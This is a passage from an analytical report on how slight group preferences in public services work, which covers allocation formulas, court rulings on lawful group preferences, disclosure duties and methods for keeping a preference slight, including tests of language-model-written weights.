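Pittsburgh's preference held because officials directly fixed what they cared about, a patient's chance, and no later step in the draw could change it. The 300 points in Paris and the blood-type points for lungs fed into a ranking, so their effect depended on everyone else's scores. Boston came closer to fixing the result by applying its preference to half of the seats, but the result also depended on the order of processing.

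How long a mistake lasted depended less on the type of rule than on whether anyone had planned to check for it. The lung network had promised to report results for each blood type at set dates, and Amsterdam had chosen its measure of fairness before the pilot began. Both found their problems within months. Paris and Boston had general aims but had set no figure that would count as a failure. It took angry parents to bring about a change in Paris and a team of economists to do so in Boston.

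These cases are on record because somebody measured the results or complained, so they cannot show how often preferences go wrong. The successful ones were not necessarily the most expertly designed. The lung score followed years of consultation and modelling, while clinicians in Pittsburgh put together the Evusheld lottery in two weeks.

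## When is it lawful to prefer a group, and must the rule be published?

A preference can work as officials intended and still be illegal. In the United States especially, its legality depends more on which characteristic qualifies people for it than on how slight it is. Pittsburgh's hospitals could double the chances of patients from deprived neighbourhoods, but doing the same for an ethnic group would almost certainly have been unlawful.

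Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or religion. A points bonus for women is direct discrimination against men unless an exception covers it, because a man can lose his place to a woman who had the same score before the bonus. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that doesn't mention the trait but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. Making clients apply by smartphone might disadvantage older people in this way. Positive action is an exception that lets an organisation favour a group to make up for a disadvantage or meet a particular need.

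### Michigan's twenty points

In 2003, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about University of Michigan admissions on the same day. The undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150 and guaranteed admission at 100 points. It gave 20 points to every applicant from an under-represented minority and 12 for a perfect score on the standard admissions test. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the majority struck this system down. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a narrower majority upheld the law school's system, in which staff read each file without assigning points and could count race as a "plus" among many other factors.

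The Supreme Court objected partly to the size of the bonus, finding that 20 points made race "decisive" for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. The majority also objected that the college awarded the points automatically, after checking only whether the applicant belonged to the group. A two-point bonus would have decided fewer cases, but the second objection would still have applied. The college replied that it had too many applications to consider each one individually, and the Court answered that administrative difficulty doesn't make a system constitutional. Anyone who wants software to apply a racial preference would have to overcome that reasoning.

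Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Gratz*, partly because she thought a fully disclosed system was better than one that reached similar numbers in disguise. Her objection applies well to allocation formulas. Outsiders could calculate the effect of the 20 points but not that of the law school's "plus".

### A three-week head start

In 2021, Congress set aside nearly $29 billion for restaurants hurt by the pandemic, to be given out first come, first served. For the first 21 days, the Small Business Administration would pay only restaurants that were at least 51% owned by women, veterans or "socially and economically disadvantaged" people. The agency presumed that members of certain ethnic groups were socially disadvantaged. Other owners could apply but had to wait.

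Although this formally excluded nobody, a head start on a limited fund works like a cut-off, because the others get nothing if the priority group requests the whole sum during the head start. Nine days after applications opened, requests already totaled $29 billion.

Antonio Vitolo, who is white and owned a restaurant equally with his Hispanic wife, sued. In *Vitolo, et al. v. Guzman* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. According to the majority, a government may favour a race to remedy past discrimination only if that discrimination was specific and intentional and the government had a part in it. The government must also have seriously considered race-neutral alternatives, such as priority for owners who couldn't get credit or for those who had missed out on earlier relief. The preference for women faced a somewhat easier test but also failed, because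 it covered women whose restaurants were doing well.

Veterans kept their priority even though a veteran's head start delayed Vitolo just as much as a woman's did. The different treatment therefore depends on the preferred trait, not the amount of displacement.

In dissent, Judge Bernice Donald called the priority period short and carefully calibrated. She pointed out that the agency had set aside the full sum the plaintiffs wanted, and that they had conceded that only about 20% of the money was gone when they first appealed. By 25 May, though, the agency had approved more than half of the fund for priority applicants.

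The mistake also harmed the people Congress had wanted to help. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a New York Times report, says nearly 3,000 owners with approved grants learned they couldn't be paid. According to the claimants in *Adai Holdings Inc. v. The United States of America*, the agency told them that lawsuits over the priority period had forced it to rescind the awards.

### When a plus is a minus

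In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions*. The universities had argued that race was never a negative factor and that it didn't affect many decisions. The majority replied that admissions are zero-sum, so a benefit for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest. It also noted that the universities expected their student bodies to change meaningfully if they stopped considering race, which would be impossible if no applicant lost a place because of race.

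This leaves little room for a slight racial preference. Such a preference has a purpose only if it changes who is served, and then somebody loses a place because of race. The Court's other objections included stereotyping and the lack of measurable goals or an end date. The Court still allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, provided that they treat each applicant as an individual.

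The zero-sum argument is correct for any service with a fixed capacity, but it applies equally to preferences that nobody considers unlawful, such as a bonus for low income, which takes places from people with higher incomes. *The Zero-Sum Argument, Legacy Preferences, and the Erosion of the Distinction* describes a complaint that uses the Chief Justice's words against Harvard's preferences for the children of alumni. The argument shows that a preference puts someone at a disadvantage, but a further argument is needed to show that this person should not have to bear it.

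*Affirmative Action After SFFA*, from the university lawyers' association NACUA, describes the ruling as formally narrow, since it struck down two admissions policies without overturning precedent. An agency could therefore still try to defend a racial preference, though few public services would find it worth the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Constitution and Race-Conscious Government Action* lists features that improve the odds of success, such as evidence that race-neutral alternatives had failed, a time limit and provision for waivers.

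### Federal policy since 2025

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own regulations against disparate impact in federally funded programmes, under which private individuals had been unable to sue since 2001. State laws and some federal statutes, including the one on employment, still prohibit disparate impact.

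Together, the two developments can make it legally riskier to correct an ethnic imbalance than to leave it in place. Suppose a city finds that a bonus for people without phones has moved places from one ethnic group to another. Leaving the bonus alone now carries less federal risk than before, but adjusting it to restore the ethnic balance could itself count as direct discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' exam because too few minority candidates had done well. The city in our example would face less legal risk if it changed the bonus because the bonus was missing people who needed the service.

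Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a White House memorandum of December 2025 tells agencies how to write this into contracts. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that developers must not build into a model's answers, but it allows judgements that the user requested or can readily see. This exception seems to cover a preference that an official types in, but not a vendor's hidden instruction to favour a group. The order doesn't bind cities or charities that buy models with their own money.

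### Tie-breakers in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union has drawn finer distinctions in three cases about public employers that wanted to appoint more women.

| Case | Rule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | If two candidates are equally qualified, the woman gets the job | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to the man tilt the balance in his favour | Lawful |
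| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post ahead of a better qualified man, unless the difference is too great | Unlawful |

If the helpline's preference were for women, the tie-breaker that put D ahead of C when both had 75 points could be lawful under *Marschall*, provided someone considered C's circumstances before turning him down. The five-point bonus looks more like the rule rejected in *Abrahamsson*, because it would put D ahead even if she had only 73 points to C's 75.

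That comparison is limited because the cases concern jobs and qualifications, while a score for how much a phone call would help is a prediction with a margin of error. If the program can't reliably distinguish a score of 73 from one of 75, the agency could argue that the two clients are tied. It would then have to define how close two scores must be to count as a tie. When many clients have similar scores, a broad definition would let the tie-breaker decide most of the places.

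### The Hackney housing charity

In Britain, section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 provides a general exception for positive action, allowing proportionate measures to address disadvantages or needs connected to a protected trait. Section 193 gives charities further exceptions. In the leading case on housing, the court upheld a strict rule, even though a proportionality test might seem to favour a slight preference.

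Agudas Israel, a housing charity in the London borough of Hackney, let its homes only to Orthodox Jews. A mother of four small children, two of them autistic, had a priority need for a larger home and waited longer because she was not eligible for the charity's vacant ones. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Z and another) v Hackney London Borough Council* (2020), all five judges ruled for the charity. It mainly served the Haredi community, which faced discrimination from private landlords and had particular needs. A clear, strict rule ensured that the charity's homes went towards meeting those needs.

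The scheme's small size helps to explain the result. New Law Journal's *Positive discrimination upheld in housing case* puts the charity's stock at 470 homes, about 1% of the 47,000 social housing units. The mother was excluded from those homes but could still be housed elsewhere, and the council did eventually house her. If the council had applied the same rule to all its own housing, it would presumably have lost.

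A judge assessing proportionality looks at the places still open to people outside the preferred group. A rule that reserves places entirely for that group can therefore be lawful in a small part of a system, while a slight bonus applied across the whole system can be unlawful.

### For and against preferring a group

Supporters of group preferences point out that a neutral ranking can perpetuate past exclusion because it relies on records, and people whom landlords, banks or earlier programmes turned away may have thinner records or none. Group membership can then provide information that no database holds. Hackney's Haredi families, for example, could not have supplied data on the flats that landlords had refused them. Waiting for a perfect measure of individual need also harms the people a service has already failed to reach. A witness told Congress that 41% of Black-owned and 32% of Hispanic-owned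 small businesses had failed during the pandemic, compared with 22% of white-owned ones.

Opponents can use the same figures. If 22% of white-owned businesses failed, many white owners were in serious trouble too, and a racial priority put them behind minority owners who were doing well. The Sixth Circuit imagined two friends with ruined restaurants, one Indian and one Afghan, and only the Indian would be presumed disadvantaged. Officials must decide who belongs to which group and when to stop, and they tend to do both badly. The person who loses a place did nothing to cause the disadvantage and may be just as badly off.

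Much of this dispute depends on what an agency can record. If it can ask restaurants about lost income or refused loans, using race or sex instead is hard to justify, because asking directly identifies more of the owners who were harmed. A group preference is easier to justify when the harm is real but leaves no record, though the agency still needs some evidence that the group's members commonly suffer it. Some opponents would reject racial preferences however good this evidence was, because they consider it wrong in principle for a government to sort people by race.

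### One instruction, three features

Suppose an official types "slightly favour people who are hard to reach", and the software gives a single feature a weight ratio of 1.25. The legal position depends on which feature it is.

A preference by **income** is the easiest to defend legally. American courts require only that it have a rational basis, and neither the EU's equality directives nor the British Equality Act lists income as a protected trait. Someone could still claim that the preference indirectly disadvantages an age group or a sex, but the agency would have a good answer if low income does make people harder to reach.

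American courts look at the motive for preferring a **neighbourhood**. Boston once filled most places at its selective public schools by postcode, with the poorest areas choosing first. A parents' group argued that the aim was to admit fewer white and Asian pupils. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in December 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The law remains contested. *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (Starr, 2024) centres on whether courts will go on to reject neutral policies because their aims concern race. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *Discrimination By Proxy* argues that a neutral rule with a racial purpose and effect deserves the same strict scrutiny as an open racial preference. In non-binding guidance from July 2025, the Justice Department similarly warned recipients of federal money against targeting areas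 because of their racial make-up.

The EU's highest court also considered a rule based on neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had hung the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason, and that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could also complain. A bonus for a district would help its residents rather than harm them, but someone in the next district could still ask whether ethnicity was the reason for it.

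**Language** is the riskiest of the three because it is closest to ethnicity. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) that for some groups, courts might have to treat language as a surrogate for race. In Britain and the EU, a weight for speakers of one language could disadvantage other ethnic groups, so the agency would have to justify it. The agency could justify it if the service's messages weren't available in that language. It would struggle to defend a bonus like the one Gemini gave Gujarati speakers, since no official had asked for it or could explain it.

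An agency can reduce the risk by recording the difficulty itself. The criterion "Cannot follow a call in any language the helpline offers" covers everyone with that problem and leaves out bilingual people who don't have it. It will still favour some ethnic groups over others, but the agency can explain why.

A language model complicates the question of motive. If it writes in its reasoning that it picked a neighbourhood because the residents belong to a certain minority, a claimant could present that text as evidence of a racial purpose, even if the official who typed "hard to reach" never thought about race. No court appears to have decided whether the model's stated reason or the official's purpose would count.

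### Formulas that people could not challenge

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2016, the state replaced the nurses' judgment with a formula. Under the formula, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Litigation revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which had reduced many people's hours. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018 because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Because the ruling concerned procedure, the state could in principle have reused the same formula after giving proper notice. But a proper consultation might have exposed the error before anyone lost care.

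The British Home Office used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green. Nationality was one of the factors, and the Home Office kept its list of suspect nationalities secret. Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, argued in a legal challenge that this was racial discrimination. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

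A British ruling that involved no algorithm may be more useful. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had kept foreign prisoners in detention after their sentences ended. Its published policy favoured release, but officials were following an unpublished one that favoured detention in nearly every case. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, partly because people need to know the actual policy to argue their own case. An agency that publishes the word "slightly" but applies a ratio of 21 to 1 could face a similar objection.

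### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant has produced the largest of these cases. It began in May 2020 and now pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults under 60 with almost no income. People could apply only online. The authorities then automatically checked applicants' finances against government databases and bank accounts, and disqualified anyone whose deposits exceeded R624 in a month.

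When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court. They cited researchers' estimate that about 35% of eligible claimants were wrongly rejected because of outdated unemployment data.

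In the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala found several of the regulations unconstitutional. Many of the poorest people have no smartphone or internet connection, so an online-only process excluded people the grant was meant for. The government knew the databases were out of date. The bank check treated a loan, a gift or money held for a relative as income. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence. Twala accepted that a large programme needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed questions about how applicants supported themselves. But he concluded that officials had used the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money.

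The South African case is relevant because the rule applied in practice differed from the written one. The regulations offered the grant to people with insufficient means, but applicants also needed a way to get online, a clean database record and no irregular deposits. These extra conditions were a hidden targeting rule, even though anyone could read the regulations. However, the case didn't involve a preference for a group, and South Africa's constitution contains a right to social assistance that many countries lack.

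The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury's lawyer said that what the applicants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion, and that in a system of this size "some compromises have to be made". The lawyer for the social security agency warned that processing about 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". These objections are serious because money spent on caseworkers can't go to grants. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority. He argued that if the government couldn't afford to pay everyone who qualified, it should openly change the eligibility criteria instead of relying on barriers and faulty databases.

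Brickhill's argument applies to any service that must turn people away. Voters can see and dispute a limit in the published criteria, whereas a limit that operates through an error rate falls on whoever has the worst records.

The Global Center on AI Governance joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers expertise. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) summarises the centre's argument that such systems can be harmful and discriminatory without safeguards. Mark Gaffley, a director of the centre, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

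As of 25 November 2026, the judges had still not ruled. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is holding back a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### What an agency must disclose

No single rule obliges every public body to publish its allocation formula. France comes closest. A 2016 law requires its larger public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, and to explain to anyone who asks how the algorithm was applied to them. Britain has a standard for publishing records of algorithmic tools, and government policy requires central departments to follow it. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but an inventory can list a system without giving its weights.

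South African courts have focused on the reasons for a policy. In *Mazibuko* (2009), a case about water supply that Twala relied on, the Constitutional Court held that a government challenged over social rights must disclose how it formed its policy, including its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for the one it chose. An official who let a language model pick a ratio of 21 to 1 would have trouble explaining that choice.

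EU data protection law gives individuals a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and how, so a complex formula alone isn't enough. The court suggested that telling them how different data would have changed the result could help. For a soft preference, this could mean telling a rejected client, "You would have received a call if the bonus for clients without a phone had not applied."

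The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. Providers must examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system, tell people that it is used in decisions about them and, in many cases, explain its role on request. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

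The Act also allows checks on traits that an agency may not record, such as caste at ARMMAN. Under strict safeguards, providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a points table like the one in Paris. It probably does cover a system in which a language model writes the weights, but only if the service counts as essential public assistance, which is uncertain for a charity's phone calls. An agency could therefore publish everything the Act requires without disclosing its most influential formula.

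## How can a slight preference be specified and tested so that it stays slight?

An official who writes "slightly" usually has a view about who should get the service, but not about the size of a bonus. Officials are therefore safer stating the result they want from the preference and calculating the weight from that. Pittsburgh's hospitals did this when they doubled some patients' chances. By contrast, the designers of the American lung score set the blood-type points in advance and learned their effect only after the launch.

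### From a ratio of chances to a bonus

Take the 1,000 applicants again, with 500 in the named group and 100 places. Suppose officials decide that "slightly" means members of the named group are 1.2 times as likely to get a place as other applicants. The group should then get 54.5 places on average and the other applicants 45.5, which gives each member of the group a 10.9% chance and everyone else a 9.1% chance.

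As before, each group has *n* people, their scores lie evenly across a range of width *w*, and there are *K* places. A bonus of *b* gives the named group a lead of *n* × *b*/*w* places, so the ratio of chances *r* is

r = (K + n × b/w) / (K − n × b/w)

Solving this for the bonus gives

b = (w × K / n) × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

With scores from 0 to 1, the right bonus is 0.018. With scores from 0.45 to 0.55, it is 0.0018.

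Neither number stays right if conditions change. If the agency fixes the bonus at 0.018 and the next applicants have the bunched scores, the places split 95.5 to 4.5 and the ratio of chances is 21 instead of 1.2. With the same bonus and spread-out scores, the ratio is also 21 if the agency has only ten places, and 1.05 if it has 400. An agency that wants a constant ratio has to recalculate the bonus whenever the applicants or the capacity change.

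Real scores aren't evenly spread, but the agency can find the bonus without a formula. It ranks the two groups separately and takes the top 55 people from the named group and the top 45 from the other. The difference between the lowest successful scores in the two groups is the bonus that produces this split. If the agency published that difference, applicants could see how large the preference was in that round. With scores from 0 to 1, the preference lowers the average score of the people served by less than a tenth of a percent.

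A slight preference is harder to set in a planner like SAHELI, because each week's calls affect who would benefit from a call later. The agency would have to simulate several weight ratios and keep the one that brings the named group's share served closest to the target.

### The baseline

"1.2 times as high" can also mean different things when the groups' chances already differ. In ARMMAN's 2022 call list, mothers with no formal education were about twice as likely as other mothers to get a call, although the formula contained no preference for them. A rule that set their chance at 1.2 times that of other mothers would have given them fewer calls.

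In VORTEX's simulation, low-income mothers were half of the population but got only 88 of 400 calls under the base reward. An official who trusted that ranking and wanted to adjust it slightly might raise low-income mothers' calls relative to everyone else's by a fifth, which would give them 101 calls. If the official considered the ranking unfair, the goal might instead be for low-income mothers to get 1.2 times as many calls as everyone else, or 218. Both are defensible readings of "slightly prefer", and both give low-income mothers far fewer calls than the 300 they got under the simulated preference.

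In the reconstruction, a tiny increase in the bonus raised the number of calls from 212 to 300, so a bonus that produces 218 may be hard to find. In such cases, the agency may do better to set the number of calls directly.

### What each form guarantees

An agency can aim for the same split of about 55 to 45 in several ways. The table uses the example of 100 places shared between the two groups of 500 people each.

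| Form | Setting | What it guarantees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 1.2 tickets to 1 | A ratio of chances, while places are scarce | Ignores how much each person would benefit |
| Reserve | 55 places, filled first | A number of places | Depends on the order of processing |
| Floor for the other group | 45 places | That the other group keeps those places | Expresses no preference by itself |
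| Tie-breaker | None | That nobody loses to a lower score | Depends on how many people tie |
| Diminishing returns | Weights of 1.2 to 1 | Some places for both groups | Over-serves small groups unless corrected |

The **weighted lottery** keeps the ratio near 1.2 however close the scores are, but with places for 800 of the 1,000 people, the ratio falls to about 1.08 because most people win anyway. With 100 places, the named group would also get fewer than half of them in about one draw in seven. Separate draws, with 55 places for the named group and 45 for everyone else, would prevent this.

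The lottery's main drawback is that it ignores the scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score of the people served drops from 0.95 to about 0.5. If they run from 0.45 to 0.55, it drops only from 0.545 to 0.5. A lottery therefore lowers the average score least when scores are close together, which is also when a bonus is most likely to exclude people.

A **reserve** of 55 places gives the intended split of 55 to 45 if the agency fills the reserved places first. If it fills the open places first, an alternative that economists calculated for Boston, the split is 77.5 to 22.5, and a reserve of only ten places would give the intended split. The size of a reserve therefore indicates little about the split unless the agency also states the order.

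A **floor** works best as a safeguard against weights that are too large. If the agency guarantees 45 of 100 places to people outside the named group, even a weight ratio of 21 can't push the split beyond 55 to 45. This is useful when a language model writes the weights, but a floor won't correct a weight that is too small.

The effect of a **tie-breaker**, which seems the mildest form of preference, depends on how scores are rounded. With exact scores, ties are so rare that it does almost nothing. Suppose an agency has 100 places and rounds scores between 0 and 1 to one decimal place. The 50 people who round to 1.0, half of them from the named group, all get places. Another 100 people tie at 0.9 for the remaining 50 places, and the tie-breaker gives all of those to the named group, which ends up with 75 places to everyone else's 25. If all the scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, practically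 everyone ties at 0.5 and the named group gets every place.

With **diminishing returns**, each further place for a group adds less to the total than the previous one did. The usual way to achieve this is with logarithms. If the named group gets *x* of the 100 places and its weight is *v*, the planner maximises

v × ln(x) + ln(100 − x)

The total is highest where x / (100 − x) = v, so the ratio between the two groups' places equals the weight. A weight of 1.2 splits 100 places 54.5 to 45.5. Neither group can end up with nothing, because the logarithm of a group's places falls without limit as that number approaches zero. Small changes in the weight also have small effects, unlike in the simple weighted sum, where weights of 51 and 49 could give one group everything. But an excessive weight still produces a strong preference, and a weight of 21 gives a split of 95.5 to 4.5.

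It also leaves out the size of the groups. If the named group had 100 members and the other group 900, a weight of 1.2 would still produce a split of 54.5 to 45.5, and each member of the named group would have almost 11 times the chance of someone in the other group. Multiplying each logarithm by the size of its group corrects this. The split becomes 11.8 to 88.2, and the ratio of chances falls to 1.2.

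### Points against quotas

Choosing between a points bonus and a fixed number of places is harder when the agency must announce its rule before it knows who will apply. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2024) analyses this problem for a school that values both high scores and places for a disadvantaged group.

Points admit more of the group in years when its members score relatively well and fewer in other years. This tends to select stronger candidates, but the numbers vary. A quota keeps the numbers steady, even in a year when the group's scores are relatively poor. In the paper's simplest example, the advantage of points over a quota is

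(κ / 2) × (1 − κ × γ × β) × Var(ω)

Here κ is the group's share of applicants, and γ is the value the school places on admitting the group's first member. β measures how quickly that value declines as the school admits more members, and Var(ω) measures how much the other applicants' scores vary between years. Points are better if κ × γ × β is below 1, and a quota is better if it is above 1. A larger Var(ω) makes the choice matter more but never changes which rule is better.

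An official who would be equally content with 50 or 70 places for the named group has a low β and should use points. If the official would consider 70 places a serious overshoot, β is higher and there is more reason to fix the number of places. The word "slightly" suggests some concern about overshooting but doesn't specify how much.

Çelebi and Flynn show that a third rule is at least as good as either. Under an adaptive priority mechanism, the bonus shrinks as more members of the group get in. In the simple example, the best bonus after *y* members is

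A(y) = γ × (1 − β × y)

The procedure is no harder to run than an ordinary ranking. The agency ranks each group by score, gives each person a bonus set by how many people in their group scored higher, and then ranks everyone together.

A shrinking bonus would greatly reduce the problem with the fixed bonus of 0.05. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.05 and falls steadily to zero at 60 places:

| Scores | Places for the named group, fixed bonus | Places for the named group, shrinking bonus |
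|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| From 0.45 to 0.55 | 100 | 56.8 |

With the shrinking bonus, bunched scores move only about five more places, and the agency doesn't have to predict how the scores will be distributed. In the paper's general model, the best adaptive rule likewise depends only on what officials value, while the best points bonus or quota normally also depends on their beliefs about future applicants.

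The agency can publish the rule as a table. In an invented example from the paper, applicants from one group get 10 extra points when the school has admitted nobody from that group, 6 when it has admitted 10, and 0 when it has admitted 25. A school can use the same schedule for every group, so that groups with fewer admitted applicants get larger bonuses. The law might still treat this as a group preference if the groups were racial.

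Çelebi and Flynn tested the idea on data from Walter Payton College Preparatory High School, Chicago's most selective public school. From 2013 to 2017, the city reserved 17.5% of the school's seats for each of four neighbourhood tiers and left 30% open to everyone. The city did face uncertainty, since the lowest successful score from the poorest tier ranged from 769 to 838 out of 900 over those years.

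Çelebi and Flynn estimate that the adaptive rule would have removed 37.5% of the city's loss, by its own values, from falling short of a diverse intake. That is 2.3 times the estimated gain from a 2012 reform that raised each reserve from 15% to 17.5%. They inferred the city's values, rather than asking officials, by assuming that officials had chosen the best possible reserve size. If officials had settled on 17.5% as a political compromise, the estimate could be far too high or too low.

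### Minimum chances and fair shares in restless bandits

Researchers have also built guarantees into restless bandits, the kind of planner that ARMMAN uses. In these planners, an ordinary Whittle ranking can select the same few people repeatedly and never select the rest. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) proposes ProbFair, which guarantees everyone a minimum chance of help in every round.

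ProbFair first calculates each person's fixed chance of getting a place, based on how they tend to respond to help. No chance may fall below the floor, and the chances add up to the number of places. A draw that respects these chances then picks exactly as many people as there are places. The test used 100 simulated people, with 20 places a round for 180 rounds. The table shows how much of the unconstrained planner's benefit each method kept.

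| Method | Benefit kept |
|---|---|
| Whittle ranking, no floor | 100% |
| ProbFair, minimum chance of 5.6% | 88.7% |
| ProbFair, minimum chance of 10% | 80.8% |
| Strict rotation | 57.0% |
| Random choice | 50.0% |

A floor of 10% commits half the places, since an equal chance for everyone would be 20%, but it reduces the benefit by only about a fifth. Some of that loss comes from ProbFair's fixed chances, which don't respond to a person's current state, so ProbFair lost 2.6% even with no floor.

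A service could use such a floor to protect people outside the named group. The floor limits how far a preference can go, but the preference still needs a target. Someone whose chance stayed at the 5.6% minimum each round could also face a long wait, averaging about 18 rounds, and roughly one in eighteen such people would get nothing in 50 rounds. Herlihy and colleagues considered guaranteeing each person a turn within a set period, but found that a Whittle index can't provide this while scoring each person independently, because whether someone gets a turn depends on everyone else's index.

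Other methods aim to balance results between groups. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares maximising total benefit with the egalitarian and Nash rules, which *Balancing Act*'s adjudicator also offers. The Nash rule maximises a product, which is equivalent to maximising a sum of logarithms.

Their small example divides two units of help between two groups. The first group's outcome is 2*b* + 1 and the second's is 4(*b* + 1), where *b* is the number of units each receives. Maximising the total gives both units to the second group, which is more responsive, for outcomes of 1 and 12. Helping the worst-off group gives both units to the first group, for outcomes of 5 and 4. Maximising the product gives one unit to each, for outcomes of 3 and 8.

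In a simulated maternal health programme, the two alternatives lowered overall efficiency by at most 15% and made the groups' outcomes two to four times as equal. In the team's other tests, always helping the worst-off group sent large amounts of resources to groups that hardly responded to help, while maximising the product over-served the smallest group, much as the uncorrected logarithms did in the example of 100 and 900 people. The team fixed the over-serving by enlarging the smaller groups with copies of their members, calculating the allocation, and scaling it back to the real group sizes.

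Several related studies also report that fairness reduces overall performance only modestly. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) adds fairness constraints without a significant loss of overall quality. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result when the planner also has to learn how people respond to help. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Sood, Jain and Gujar, 2024) gives each person turns in proportion to merit, which resembles a weighted lottery. It bases merit on how well a person does in the long run, so the method could favour people who need little help. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) adds fairness constraints to the scheduling of jobs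 with deadlines, because a Whittle ranking may deprive one demographic group of service.

These results show that an agency can usually prevent exclusion without giving up most of the benefit, but they don't show how to make a preference slight. The methods are designed for equal outcomes, minimum chances or shares based on merit, so an agency would have to add a target such as 1.2 and test whether the planner meets it.

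### When people arrive one at a time

Helplines and shelters often have to accept or refuse each person before they know who will come next, so they can't rank everyone first. Strict priority then wastes places. If an agency gives a place to someone of middling priority, a person with higher priority may arrive after the places have run out. To rule this out, the agency has to turn away people it could have served. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) proves that even with three priority levels, the number of wasted places can grow in proportion to the number of arrivals.

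Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, avoid this by making the guarantee hold on average. Each group has a priority weight between 0 and 1, and its expected share of what it asks for must be at least that weight times a common guarantee. For any known pattern of demand, the best common guarantee is

1 / (1 + R)

where *R* is the total demand, with each group's demand multiplied by its weight, divided by capacity. Suppose each of the two groups makes 500 requests for the 100 places, and the weights are 1 and 1/1.2. *R* is then about 9.2. The named group can count on at least 9.8% of its requests and the other group on at least 8.2%. If the probabilities of requests stay the same over time, the guarantees rise to about 10.9% and 9.1%, practically the same as if the agency had known all the requests beforehand.

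This comes close to stating a preference as an outcome, but the figures are minimums. A policy that gave the named group far more than its minimum would still comply if the other group got its 8.2%, so the agency would need to add a maximum. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single day, when one group may get nothing by chance. Averbakh and colleagues therefore suggest judging a food bank, for example, by its totals over many days.

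### Testing the clause before launch

Whatever form the preference takes, the most informative test is to run the system on the same applicants with and without it, keeping everything else fixed, including the random numbers in any simulation. The agency then lists who gets in because of the preference and who drops out, so an official can judge whether the effect is slight without understanding the formula. With the solved bonus of 0.018 and spread-out scores, four or five people out of 100 would change places, compared with 50 under the fixed bonus of 0.05 and bunched scores.

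The agency should also read some of the cases whose outcomes changed. A short comparison of the people who gained and lost places would have shown that Gemini misread "technical challenges", which the percentages by group did not reveal.

If a language model reads the clause, the agency needs to test different wordings. It can replace "slightly" with "strongly", drop the degree word, or mention the group without asking for a preference. The number of places that go to different applicants should be lowest when the clause only mentions the group, higher with "slightly", and highest with "strongly". If "slightly" and "strongly" produce the same list, the degree word isn't controlling the size of the preference.

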